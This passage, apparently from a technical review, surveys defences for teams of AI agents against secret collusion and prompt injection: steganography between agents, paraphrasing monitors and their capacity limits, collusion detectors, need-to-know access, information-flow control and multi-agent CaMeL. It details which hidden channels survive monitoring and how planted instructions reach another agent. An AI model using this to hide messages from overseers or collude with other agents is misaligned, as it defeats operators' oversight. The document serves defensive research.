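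Agents can learn to collude secretly without intending to deceive. Suppose that in training an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal honestly and 12 for reaching it by collusion, but loses 5 if it is caught breaking the rules. Open collusion then scores 7 and secret collusion 12, so training that raises the total score favours secret collusion. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a badly specified objective can be enough to produce it.

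They consider several countermeasures:

- A monitor can look for unusual messages, inspect the agents' internal states and penalise hidden communication. Looking for unusual messages fails against "perfectly secure" steganography, in which messages with hidden content have exactly the same statistical distribution as messages without it.
- The operator can instruct agents to stay transparent, or retrain them to do so. Motwani and colleagues argue that retraining is generally intractable when the agents share a large or unknown body of knowledge, because any of it could serve as the basis for a code.
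- The operator can limit what agents are able to do, by restricting external tools, removing material about steganography from the training data, or limiting what agents learn while they work.
- An active monitor can intercept messages and paraphrase them.

In tests by Motwani and colleagues, about 26% of the time GPT-4 agents coordinated without an overseer noticing. The researchers judged that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the models of 2024, but warned that models were quickly getting better at hidden coordination.

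### What a rewrite removes

If a sentence has eight equally good wordings, the sender's choice among them can carry up to three bits of information, since log₂ 8 = 3. A paraphraser that chooses its own wording, regardless of which of the eight it received, removes that information.

Paraphrasing does not remove signals hidden in the choice of meaning. Motwani and colleagues show that under ideal paraphrasing, a hidden channel can carry at most the "semantic entropy" of the messages, the uncertainty about what the sender will mean. If an analyst could plausibly recommend any of three suppliers, the recommendation has up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of semantic entropy. The paraphraser has to preserve the recommendation because it is the point of the message.

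The paraphraser must also be unable to read the hidden signal and carry it into the new version. A model as capable as the colluders might recognise their code and preserve it as part of the meaning, or might be colluding with them. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, therefore call for a paraphraser too weak to recognise and preserve such a code, and in most of their experiments GPT-3.5 rewrote GPT-4's output. But a weak model may also fail to understand what it is rewriting. This problem gets worse as the gap widens between the strongest agents and the strongest model an operator can trust.

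### How much information survives

Roger and Greenblatt studied a single model that hides its reasoning from a human reader, but their measurement applies equally to a message between two agents. They gave an encoder a question and a random string of bits, and the encoder had to hide the string in its answer to the question. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. The encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models without limit and use a method agreed in advance. Roger and Greenblatt intended this to give them more help than a real model would have when hiding information.

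If the string has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly a fraction f of the time, their estimate of the information that gets through is

C = n − f × log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) × log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains about the string after decoding. For a 4-bit string, the formula gives 4 bits if the decoder always recovers the string, 1.05 if it does so half the time, and 0 if it does so one time in 16, the rate expected from guessing. The formula counts a partly correct string as entirely wrong, so it somewhat underestimates how much information gets through, although two other estimation methods gave similar results.

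Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. Only the hiding methods that damaged answer quality most kept more than 1 bit. Average answer length ranged from 748 to 1,310 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is at most about 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt state the bound as 3 bits per kilobyte, on average and "under the right conditions". The paraphraser must see the question and keep only what is relevant to it, and an evaluator must penalise answers that look abnormal.

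A page of 500 words is about 3 kilobytes, so at this rate it could carry 9 hidden bits, enough to pick out one of 512 possibilities. A thousand such pages could carry 9,000 bits, or roughly 190 words of plain text. What that means for an operator depends on the secret:

| Hidden content | Bits | Paraphrased text needed at 3 bits per kilobyte |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three suppliers to back | 1.6 | About half a kilobyte |
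| A random 12-character password | 79 | About 9 pages |
| A page of plain text | 24,000 | About 2,700 pages |

Colluders would need somewhat more text than this to correct errors. Even so, a bound that makes smuggling out a document impractical barely delays two agents that only have to agree on a vote.

The bound was also measured only on the methods that Roger and Greenblatt built, so a better method could exceed it. They didn't test encoders that adapt to the paraphraser or attack it with their own instructions. They also point out a weakness that a stronger paraphraser would reduce but not remove. Suppose a hidden message has n bits, and the paraphraser and the receiver each detect it with probability q, independently of one another. The message gets through when the receiver detects it and the paraphraser does not, so on average about n × q × (1 − q) bits survive. For a 30-bit message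 and a q of 0.9, 2.7 bits still survive on average.

More recent evidence, however, shows that agents can learn hidden signals that survive paraphrasing. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing disrupted a hidden channel that current agents had already established. Without paraphrasing, receivers identified a secret with four possible values 98.8% of the time, or about 1.89 bits per message by Roger and Greenblatt's formula. But when a paraphraser rewrote every message from the start, all three pairs of agents tested still learned to communicate, although three pairs are too few to show how often this would happen.

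### What rewriting costs a team that writes software

On maths problems, Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. On varied general instructions, it lowered the answers' quality score by 8%. At the prices and speeds of October 2023, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time.

Paraphrasing reduced performance much more in a test in ChatDev, a system in which several agents develop software together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report results for five games, with ten runs per game under each condition. The plain paraphraser received only the message, while the context-aware one also received information about the context. The table gives the number of runs that produced a fully working game, followed by the overall numbers of partial successes and failures.

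| Game | No paraphrasing | Plain | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MazeGenerator | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Painter | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2048 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| WordExpand | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Poker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All full successes (of 50) | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| All partial successes | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| All failures | 16 | 30 | 33 |

These figures count games that worked, so the fall from 15 to 4 measures how much paraphrasing harmed legitimate work, not how many hidden signals it destroyed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that covert channels persisted despite the paraphrasing, but the counts of working games are not evidence for or against that claim.

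The sample is small. If the 50 runs in each condition were independent, a difference as large as 15 full successes versus 4 would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. But Painter accounts for seven of the eleven lost successes. Without it, full successes fell from 8 of 40 to 4 with plain paraphrasing and 2 with context-aware paraphrasing, and a drop from 8 to 4 could easily be chance. The failures are better evidence, since even without Painter they rose from 14 of 40 to 24 under both kinds of paraphrasing. The difference between the two paraphrasers is too small to interpret.

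Software is hard to paraphrase because changing its wording can change what it does. If one agent defines a function called "place_order" and the paraphraser changes the name to "submit_order" in a single message, the program no longer runs. Part numbers, prices, bank details and quotations from a contract must also stay exact. Rewriting a message also invalidates the sender's digital signature, which is a problem when an operator uses both paraphrasing and signatures.

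If the operator tells the paraphraser to leave exact content unchanged, a sender can hide information in that content. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number in a cryptographic program. The paraphraser may suspect that the number carries a message but be unable to supply another that works. It also may not know whether it can safely swap two steps in a program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest coding standards that leave the sender fewer choices, along with penalties for text that is unusually hard to paraphrase. In the purchasing team, an ordinary program could check prices and part numbers against the supplier's file while the paraphraser rewrote only the prose around them.

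### Measuring a hidden signal by its effect

The ChatDev results also show why a fall in performance after paraphrasing is poor evidence of collusion. The paraphraser may have removed a hidden signal or damaged ordinary content. If performance doesn't fall, the agents may have had no hidden signal, or one that survived paraphrasing.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a measure that avoids this ambiguity by comparing how useful the same message is to two readers. One is the receiver, which may know the code. The other is a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know it. The auditor gives both of them a task, with and without the message, and calculates

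gain = score with the message − score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can access. Suppose an auditor asks the reviewer and a sentinel which of three suppliers the analyst secretly favours. Without the analyst's message, each is right 33% of the time. With it, the reviewer is right 83% of the time and the sentinel 43%. The gains are 50 and 10 points, so the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 0.8.

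This approach doesn't require a sample of innocent messages for comparison. In principle, it works even against perfectly secure steganography, because hidden content is useful only if it improves the receiver's decisions. Anwar and colleagues list three requirements. The auditor must be able to intercept the message and replay it to both readers, test their responses without real consequences, and see the effect during the test. The test would therefore miss a signal that influences a vote three months later.

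The result also depends on the auditor's question and the choice of sentinel. A weak sentinel can gain more from a message than a strong receiver because it had more room to improve, which makes the gap negative. The opposite error also seems likely in a real team. A reviewer that has worked with an analyst for weeks may get more out of an honest message than an outsider would, and that difference would look like a hidden signal.

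A message can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In a test with loan applications, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to convey applicants' nationality indirectly in its summaries. An outside model could extract as much from the summaries as the trained one could, so there was no positive gap, even though the summaries conveyed information that should have played no part in the decision.

Most of the experiments used artificial codes and a single model reading its own reasoning. In one, the researchers trained models to track a sequence of coin flips using a private vocabulary. The normalised gap was close to 0 when the receiver and sentinel were the same model, and 0.92 when the receiver had the larger of two vocabularies and the sentinel knew neither. When a sentinel had more time to reason about the text, it worked out the vocabulary more often and the gap shrank.

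Anwar and colleagues then used the gap to train a small paraphraser with 3 billion parameters. A paraphraser can reduce the gap by making the message less useful to the receiver or more useful to the sentinel. They rewarded the model for a low gap but penalised it if the receiver's answer changed, so that it could not succeed by destroying the content. Unlike a second paraphraser trained only to preserve answers and task performance, this model nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden content readable to the sentinel.

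The older approach relied on a paraphraser that could not decode the hidden messages, whereas this one has to learn to translate them into plain language, so the operator must trust it to translate faithfully. The receiver still gets the information, but a monitor can now read it too and decide whether to block it. Training also required a receiver that could already decode the messages, on a task with only two possible answers. An operator facing an unknown code between two agents would have no such receiver, unless one of the suspected agents could be used as the receiver in a test.

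### Fixed message formats

An operator can also replace free text with a fixed format, in which each field has a list of permitted values and a program rejects anything else. The analyst might report a supplier (one of three), a level of confidence (low, medium or high) and a main reason (one of eight). That allows 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 messages, so the contents of one message can carry at most log₂ 72, or about 6.2, bits. Without the reason, the limit is about 3.2 bits.

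This limit is close to the 9 bits estimated for a paraphrased page, but it is much more dependable because it comes from counting the possible messages. It holds however clever the colluders are, whereas the paraphrasing estimate depends on which hiding methods the researchers tried. Formats also preserve exact values, such as part numbers. If a program can check a value against a trusted record, such as the supplier's file, the sender cannot vary it to hide a signal.

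*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that any claim about a covert channel is a claim about capacity and needs a number. For agents that write freely, it proposes estimating the remaining capacity by attacking the monitor with adversarial encoders, much as Roger and Greenblatt did. For agents that fill in fixed fields, the operator can calculate an upper limit on the capacity of the contents in advance.

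Agents can also send hidden signals through channels other than message contents. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, lists four that remain when a system forbids raw data streams: when an agent acts, how long its output is, whether it makes a request, and which of several legitimate answers it selects. It proposes releasing requests in batches at fixed times, padding outputs to a standard size, limiting the number of requests, and requiring fixed templates for sensitive work. The stated aim is to reduce covert channels to a low rate that an operator can model and monitor, since they cannot be eliminated.

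Fixed formats suit routine exchanges, such as votes or purchase orders, but work badly when an agent has to report something the designer didn't foresee. If the analyst discovers that a supplier is about to close its factory, that might not fit any of the eight reasons. Adding a free-text field for such cases would again let agents hide signals in their wording, although the operator could paraphrase that field alone.

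Some evidence suggests that fixed formats need not stop agents from doing complex work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a travel-planning assistant behind three "firewalls". The first converts outsiders' free-form requests into a fixed protocol, the second withholds unnecessary personal data, and the third checks each proposed action. Together they reduced leaks of private data from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries from 45% to 0%, while the assistant could still handle complicated plans. However, the test involved threats from outside parties rather than colluding agents, and the results don't separate the effect of the fixed protocol from that of the other two firewalls.

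### Looking for collusion in behaviour

Another approach leaves the messages unchanged and searches the records for signs of coordination. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, considers agents that belong to different organisations, so that no operator can inspect them all. The proposed detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- Over many runs, a statistical measure of dependence shows whether one agent's output predicts an outcome that it should not, such as who wins a contract.
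- The program shuffles the agents' identities and checks whether the real pattern of outcomes stands out from the shuffled ones.
- The wording of messages may differ from that of normal messages in the same context.
- The timing and frequency of actions may be unusual.
- The order of tool calls, or the values agents pass to the tools, may be unusual.

The program combines these into one score and uses runs known to be honest to set the alarm threshold, so that false alarms stay at a chosen rate. It works from stored records, so it doesn't slow the agents down, but an alarm may come after the order has gone out.

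Ghanem derives a limit that applies to every detector of this type. Let ε be the relative entropy between honest and collusive behaviour, a measure of how different the two look in the records. Then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

If ε is 0.005 for each decision and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases from a single decision. But relative entropies add up across independent decisions, so after 100 of them ε is 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. A real detector might do much worse. To benefit from the accumulated evidence, the operator has to keep records across sessions under stable identities.

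Sending less hidden information usually makes ε smaller, so patient colluders that need only a few bits are the hardest to catch. Paraphrasing is also least effective against them. Ghanem has not yet measured the detector's performance, and the result tables contain illustrative placeholders.

Ghanem compares the proposal with three earlier detectors. *Audit the Whisper* also looks for statistical dependence in the records, but it was tested on agents without tools, using a fixed family of codes. *Colosseum* looks at how the agents' decisions affect outcomes, so it works best when collusion visibly distorts those outcomes. It may detect little if the analyst and the reviewer shift only an occasional close decision. NARCBench reads the models' internal activations and has the best reported results of the three. The firm in the purchasing example could use this method on agents it ran on its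 own computers, but not on a supplier's agents.

### What lies outside a paraphraser's reach

A paraphraser changes only the wording of a message, so it cannot remove a signal carried by which true fact an agent mentions, when the agent sends its message, or which of two acceptable actions it takes. To remove a signal carried by meaning, it would have to change what the message means. Motwani and colleagues point out that a paraphraser often lacks the information to determine whether this would be safe. For example, an agent may have done its tasks in a certain order because of an event the paraphraser has no record of, or because the order was the signal.

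Paraphrasing should help against infection only when the attack depends on exact wording. A rewrite may well break hostile text that relies on a particular string of characters. A context-aware paraphraser might also drop an instruction unrelated to the task. But most of the danger in the purchasing team comes from text that is harmful because of its meaning. If the retriever passes on a false delivery date, a faithful paraphrase contains the same false date. The studies described here measured hidden signals and the quality of legitimate work, not how much paraphrasing slows an infection, so this assessment rests on reasoning.

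Paraphrasing could make an infection harder to notice. Suppose a request to change a supplier's bank details arrives in the clumsy, insistent language typical of prompt injection. The paraphraser turns it into a polite sentence that reads like an ordinary message from a colleague, and a detector that relies on unusual wording is then less likely to flag it. An operator who uses both should therefore run the detector on the original message.

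The paraphraser also has to read every hostile message, so an instruction hidden in one could take control of it. The paraphraser needs no tools, credentials or memory of earlier messages, and withholding all three limits how much an attacker could do with it and for how long.

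## Limiting what each agent can see

A visibility limit withholds content from an agent, whereas a paraphraser changes the wording of a message but still conveys its meaning. An agent can't obey an instruction it never reads or leak a price it never learns, however easy its model is to fool. But it may do its job badly if the limit withholds something it needs.

Operators can limit four things, and each limit addresses a different failure:

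- Limits on messages and history keep an agent from reading conversations outside its job, which slows infection. They made attacks less successful in Lee and Tiwari's chains of agents.
- Limits on shared memory set who can read and write each part of it. They address infection that outlasts its source, such as a planted note that misleads an agent a week later.
- Limits on private data address leaks, including those by honest agents that share more than the task requires.
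- Limits on knowledge of peers hide who wrote a message, how others voted or what credibility scores they have. They help agents to judge independently, and they make it harder for colluders to find each other and check that a partner kept its side of a bargain.

### Need-to-know access

Under need-to-know access, an agent can read an item only if its current task requires it. The operator lists the tasks, works out what data each one needs, and denies everything else by default. In the purchasing team, the coder needs a supplier's name, a part number and a quantity, but not the retriever's web summaries. Access to the shared notebook should also be restricted, rather than left open to all six agents. The operator could give the retriever a section that only the analysts read, and keep a separate section of approved orders that only the coordinator writes and the coder reads.

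An agent shouldn't enforce its own limits, because an attacker who takes control of the agent would also control the enforcement. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose pairing each agent with a "sidecar", a separate program that handles all its messages, tool calls and requests for data. The sidecar allows, redacts or refuses each one, or asks the user to approve it. A central service that the agents cannot reach sets the rules. Every permission specifies a destination, a type of data and a purpose, and the operator can revoke it. Tran and colleagues offer this as a reference design for further research.

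Mao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSafe*, built and tested a system of need-to-know access based on security levels. Each agent has a permission level and each piece of information has a security level, and an agent can read the information only if its own level is at least as high. The system handles a message in four steps:

1. It checks whether the sender's level is at least as high as the recipient's, and refuses the message if not.
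2. It extracts every claim of identity in the message and checks that each is authentic, to catch an agent that poses as another.
3. It compares the message with a library of criteria. If the message meets all of them and the sender has a high enough level, it goes into the part of the recipient's memory reserved for that level. Otherwise it goes into a "junk" memory.
4. From time to time, a language model reviews the stored messages and moves false ones to the junk memory.

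The first step protects high-level agents by preventing low-level agents from sending them instructions. But useful information often has to travel upwards too. If the retriever has a low level because it reads web pages, it can't send the analysts a price list. The first step also doesn't stop a high-level agent from telling a low-level one a secret, so secrecy depends on the levels attached to the information.

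Mao and colleagues tested teams of six agents and one attacker on two sets of simulated personal and company data. The table shows the share of attacks that the teams withstood, averaged across the two sets.

| Attack | With AgentSafe, turn 5 | With AgentSafe, turn 50 | Without it, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking private data through agents' relationships | 80.9% | 57.4% | 24.8% |
| Confusing levels of authorisation | 87.1% | 82.5% | 50.5% |
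| Putting misinformation into memory | 92.3% | 73.9% | 16.3% |
| Deceiving agents about identity | 74.6% | 44.8% | 22.2% |

AgentSafe helped against every attack, but its protection weakened as the conversation went on. Mao and colleagues report defence success rates above 80%, but by turn 50 only three of the eight combinations of attack and data set still exceeded that, and identity deception succeeded more than half the time in both data sets. The later figures are the better guide because need-to-know access matters most in long-running teams, which accumulate the most in memory. Mao and colleagues also caution that real security boundaries are less clear than those in their simulated data.

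### Sending only what the task requires

Security levels control access to whole documents, but an agent rarely needs everything in a document it is allowed to read. An agent comparing offers may need this year's price from a contract but not the names and telephone numbers of the people who negotiated it.

*MIN-Trust* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters each message down to the minimum information that the recipient needs. A small classifier labels every sentence as essential, contextual or private. The program then passes on essential sentences unchanged, withholds private ones, and replaces contextual ones with a summary, a coded representation or, for the most sensitive, a pointer to the source that an authorised agent can follow. In the purchasing team, the contract might arrive as its price, its delivery date and a pointer to the full text.

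A second component decides how carefully to verify each exchange. Most systems relax their checks as agents build a good record, but this one adds a level of verification for sensitive information once trust is high. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent earns trust by completing tasks, which is poor evidence that it handles secrets well. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this concern in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Across several models and agent frameworks, agents that trusted each other more completed more tasks but also disclosed more than the task required. A credibility score should therefore affect how much an agent's answer counts, but not what the agent may read.

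Chen and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4 agents on 1,250 tasks that involved answering questions, using websites, summarising documents and modifying code. They planted invented secrets in the material and counted the interactions in which a secret appeared where it shouldn't.

| Method | Interactions with a leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy controls | 38.5% | 82.3% |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 25.7% | 79.1% |
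| Message filter | 12.4% | 76.8% |
| Message filter and stricter verification | 8.9% | 74.2% |
| Removing everything that might be sensitive | 3.2% | 58.6% |

The filter cut leaks by 26 percentage points and lowered task success by 5.5 points. Going from the strictest version of MIN-Trust to removing everything that might be sensitive cut leaks by only 5.7 points more and lowered task success by a further 15.6 points. The loss also depended on the task. Under the strictest version, agents using websites lost 7.5 points, while coding agents lost only 2.4 because a program's logic doesn't depend on the actual value of a password, so a pointer can replace it.

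These leak rates are probably too low. The detector searched for names, patterns such as card numbers, and text resembling the planted secrets, so it would probably miss a sentence such as "their offer is slightly below what we pay now". Chen and colleagues checked 200 of its detections by hand and found that 94.5% were real leaks, but that check can't show how many leaks the detector missed. The study has not been peer reviewed.

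An agent that only passes data along may not need to read it. *AgentCrypt* (2025) gives the example of a loan application in which one agent requests a credit score from another through three intermediaries. The intermediaries relay the score in encrypted form, and only the agent that requested it can decrypt it. This doesn't work for an agent that has to read the data, such as an analyst comparing offers.

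### Labels that travel with the data

Need-to-know access controls who opens the original file, but not what happens after an authorised agent summarises it and sends the summary to someone else. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and carrying the labels over to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one label for secrecy, which can be a list of permitted readers, and another for integrity, meaning whether the data comes from a trusted source.

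In the purchasing team, the procedure would work as follows:

1. A program labels data when it enters. A supplier's web page is untrusted and all six agents may read it. The firm's price file is trusted, but only the two analysts and the coordinator may read it.
2. When an agent uses several items to write something new, the program works out the new label from theirs. The permitted readers are those who appear on every list, and the text is trusted only if every item was. An analyst's summary of the web page and the price file is therefore untrusted, and only the analysts and the coordinator may read it.
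3. Before delivering a message, the program checks that the recipient is on the list. It would stop the analyst from sending this summary to the reviewer.
4. Before a tool acts, the program checks that the data behind the request is trustworthy enough for that action.

The last check would stop the attack on the supplier's bank details. The request comes from a web page, so it is labelled untrusted, and the retriever's summary, the coordinator's plan and the coder's script all inherit that label. The program then blocks the change to the payment record, even if no agent notices anything suspicious.

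Nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a language model's output, so the program that assigns the labels must assume that all of them did. After an agent reads one untrusted page, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, and soon the team can't do anything important. The purchasing team couldn't even place a legitimate order, since its choice of supplier depends on prices from the web.

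Costa and colleagues reduce this problem with FIDES, a system that hides data from the agent's main model until it is needed. FIDES stores an untrusted web page in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. If the main model needs something from the page, a separate model with no tools reads the page and answers in a restricted format, such as the name of one of the three suppliers. Hostile text on the page could still make the separate model name the wrong supplier, but it could not add a request to change bank details. The operator can decide that an answer in this format is safe enough for placing an order.

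FIDES was tested on single agents using AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection in the set. Its hiding mechanism also helped agents complete more tasks under strict checks. Compared with a basic agent under the same checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks turned off, practical attacks succeeded against all the designs, including FIDES, so hiding data was not enough by itself.

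### SafeFlow: following a request through a team

A request can be harmful even when each step looks reasonable. For example, one agent reads a file of passwords, a second rewrites its contents as a short note, and a third emails the note to an outside address. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to this problem. Its default policy has seven labels. Two mark protected sources (sensitive data and credentials), four mark risky actions (sending data out, running code, using special privileges and destroying data), and one marks attempts to override the team's instructions.

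SafeFlow builds a graph of the team's tasks, messages and tool calls. Each handoff, rewrite or summary copies the labels from the original. Reversible steps can go ahead, but irreversible ones wait until SafeFlow has checked the whole graph for forbidden paths, such as one from a credential to an outside email address. It releases an action only if the task requires it and its target is authorised. Language models assign the labels and reconstruct the context, so those steps can go wrong. Ordinary code then applies the rules.

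Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on four existing sets of attacks, covering prompt injection, unsafe tool use, risky code and harmful web browsing. It lowered the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The share of benign tasks completed fell from 95.0% to 90.6%, and the false alarm rate rose from 1.4% to 5.9%. On average, SafeFlow took 3.7 extra model calls and 8.8 seconds per harmful workflow.

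Carrying the labels across handoffs made a large difference. When only three of the seven labels could pass from one agent to the next, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time. The system also recovered the dangerous path in more harmful workflows when it could use everything upstream (89.2%) than when it reconstructed each step from local information only (63.5%).

The comparison with rival defences is less informative, partly because they examined only prompts and pending actions, while SafeFlow examined the entire workflow. GuardAgent, the best of the rivals on average, let 27.5% of attacks succeed. The figures for a third defence, AegisLLM, are also inconsistent. Its success rate against one set of attacks is given as 36.4% overall, but as 44.0% and 49.2% for the two groups that make up the set.

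SafeFlow also depends on complete records and correct labels. Dai and colleagues describe cases in which a missing link in the graph left the validator with disconnected events, or a weak initial label caused later checks to miss the risk. When attackers hid or divided the evidence, between 20.9% and 24.5% of attacks succeeded. The tests covered workflows of 3 to 10 steps, so they don't show how well the labels would last in a team that works for weeks.

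### Answering before discussion

Hiding agents' answers from each other can protect a vote. The coordinator sends the question to each agent separately, a program stores the answers, and no agent sees another's answer until all have responded. If the agents then discuss the question, the stored answers show which agents changed their answers.

Suppose an honest analyst and an honest reviewer each choose the better of two suppliers 80% of the time, with independent errors, and a compromised analyst always votes for the worse one. The team chooses correctly only if both honest agents are right, which happens 64% of the time. Now suppose the compromised analyst speaks first, and each honest agent that would have chosen correctly has a 25% chance of being persuaded to switch. Each is then right 60% of the time, and the team only 36%. Storing each agent's answer before it sees the others' prevents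 this loss. It also removes the advantage of speaking early, which was one reason misinformed agents influenced their peers in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*.

Discussion can also correct honest mistakes, and agents that each hold only part of the evidence can't judge well alone. One compromise is to let agents share evidence before voting but keep their recommendations private. Each agent should then get the price lists and delivery records straight from the source, since a compromised analyst could alter them before passing them on.

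If agents do discuss, the operator can hide which agent gave each answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied two biases in debates between agents: sycophancy, where an agent uncritically adopts a peer's view, and self-bias, where it sticks to its own earlier answer. They model debate as a process in which agents update their beliefs but weight their own answers differently from their peers'. Their remedy removes all identity markers from the prompt, so an agent can't tell its own earlier answer from a peer's and has to weight them equally.

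Choi and colleagues define an Identity Bias Coefficient, which measures an agent's tendency to follow a peer over itself. Measuring this bias requires comparing the agent's choices with and without names. Suppose an agent and a peer disagree 100 times, and the agent ends up with the peer's answer 60 times and its own 25 times. Those counts alone don't prove sycophancy, because the peer may have been right more often. If they change to 45 and 40 when the names are removed, most of the original difference came from the names. Choi and colleagues found identity bias to be widespread across several models and benchmarks, with sycophancy far more common than self-bias.

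Removing names stops agents from deferring to a compromised peer because of who it is, but it also stops them from discounting a peer with a bad record or giving extra weight to a specialist. The coordinator should still see the names so that it can apply credibility scores to the final vote. Anonymity is also imperfect. If only one agent writes scripts, its peers can guess who it is from its role. Colluders may also recognise each other by an agreed phrase.

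Votes and scores can stay secret too. If the compromised analyst can't see how the reviewer voted, it can't confirm that the reviewer supported the worse supplier as agreed. But in a small group, publishing the totals may reveal how agents voted. With three voters, a result of three to nil reveals every vote, and a result of two to one lets the agent on the losing side work out how both of the others voted.

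### Secrets that combine

Agents who each see only what the rules allow can still uncover a secret by combining what they know. Suppose three suppliers bid for a contract, and the firm lets analysts see totals but not individual bids. The first analyst learns that the three bids add up to £300,000. Supplier C then withdraws, and the second analyst learns that the remaining two add up to £210,000. If the analysts share these totals, they can work out that C bid £90,000.

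For totals, a program can detect this in advance. It writes each release as a row with a 1 for every bid included and a 0 for every bid left out:

- first release: (1, 1, 1)
- second release: (1, 1, 0)
- difference: (0, 0, 1)

The difference contains only C's bid, so the program should refuse the second release. It has to keep one record for all agents that can exchange messages, because separate records for the two analysts would show nothing wrong. The decision to refuse depends only on which bids are in the total, so it reveals nothing about the amounts.

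The check fails if a reader knows something that isn't in the record. If the second analyst secretly works for supplier A, it may already know that A bid £100,000. It can then subtract that from the total of £210,000 to learn that B bid £110,000, without using the first release.

Text is harder to check than bids because sentences can't be added and subtracted. *MNC* (2026), short for Minimum-Necessary Communication, avoids open-ended text by having the application generate a fixed set of possible disclosures. A monitor checks whether each disclosure is permitted and whether it contains enough for the recipient to do its job. An extended version keeps a ledger of past disclosures and estimates the risk they pose together. If no disclosure is safe, the system can delegate the work privately, decline, or ask the user. The ledger's usefulness depends on how accurate the risk estimate is, and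 the designer has to anticipate which facts could be dangerous together.

Fragments can also combine into something harmful without revealing a secret. Yang and colleagues cite work in which individually harmless pieces of a prompt become harmful when combined. Limiting what each agent sees makes this harder to notice, because an agent that sees only its own fragment has no reason to object.

### Individually protected agents can form an unsafe team

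CaMeL protects a single agent by dividing it into two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program that specifies which tools to use and in what order. A separate model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data such as web pages and emails. Hostile text in an email can therefore affect a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protection survives when CaMeL agents delegate work to each other. They built a team of three GPT-5.2 agents. One read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

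The database agent and the coordinator both followed their original programs, as CaMeL guarantees. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted text and added the outside email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

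They also prove that this problem affects any team with at least two agents and one untrusted source of data, if an agent can put the result of any tool into its request to another agent. In every such team, some user request will allow the untrusted data to change another agent's plan. Protecting each agent more carefully can't fix this, so the operator has to restrict how the agents communicate.

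Multi-CaMeL splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction, which the recipient's planning model reads, and data, which that model can use by name but cannot read. An interpreter records where each piece of data came from as it moves between agents, and it rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Results varied widely between models. Across the three setups, the success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and then to zero, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded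 against every leading model in other tests.

In this test, CaMeL on individual agents had already stopped all but about nine of 4,745 attacks (0.2%), and the rest all got through by boundary laundering. The stronger argument for multi-CaMeL is therefore the three-agent experiment, which shows that an attacker who looks for this gap can use it.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting agents individually lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned something close instead, and the next agent continued without detecting the mismatch.

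Multi-CaMeL protects the sequence of actions, but the tests used no policies on the data itself. If the purchasing team's plan already includes updating a supplier's bank details, a false account number could still arrive through the data channel. Untrusted data can also determine which of the planned branches the program takes. The proof covers teams arranged as a tree, in which every agent takes requests from a single parent, so it does not cover the purchasing team's shared notebook.

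### Assumed isolation: the Hugging Face incident

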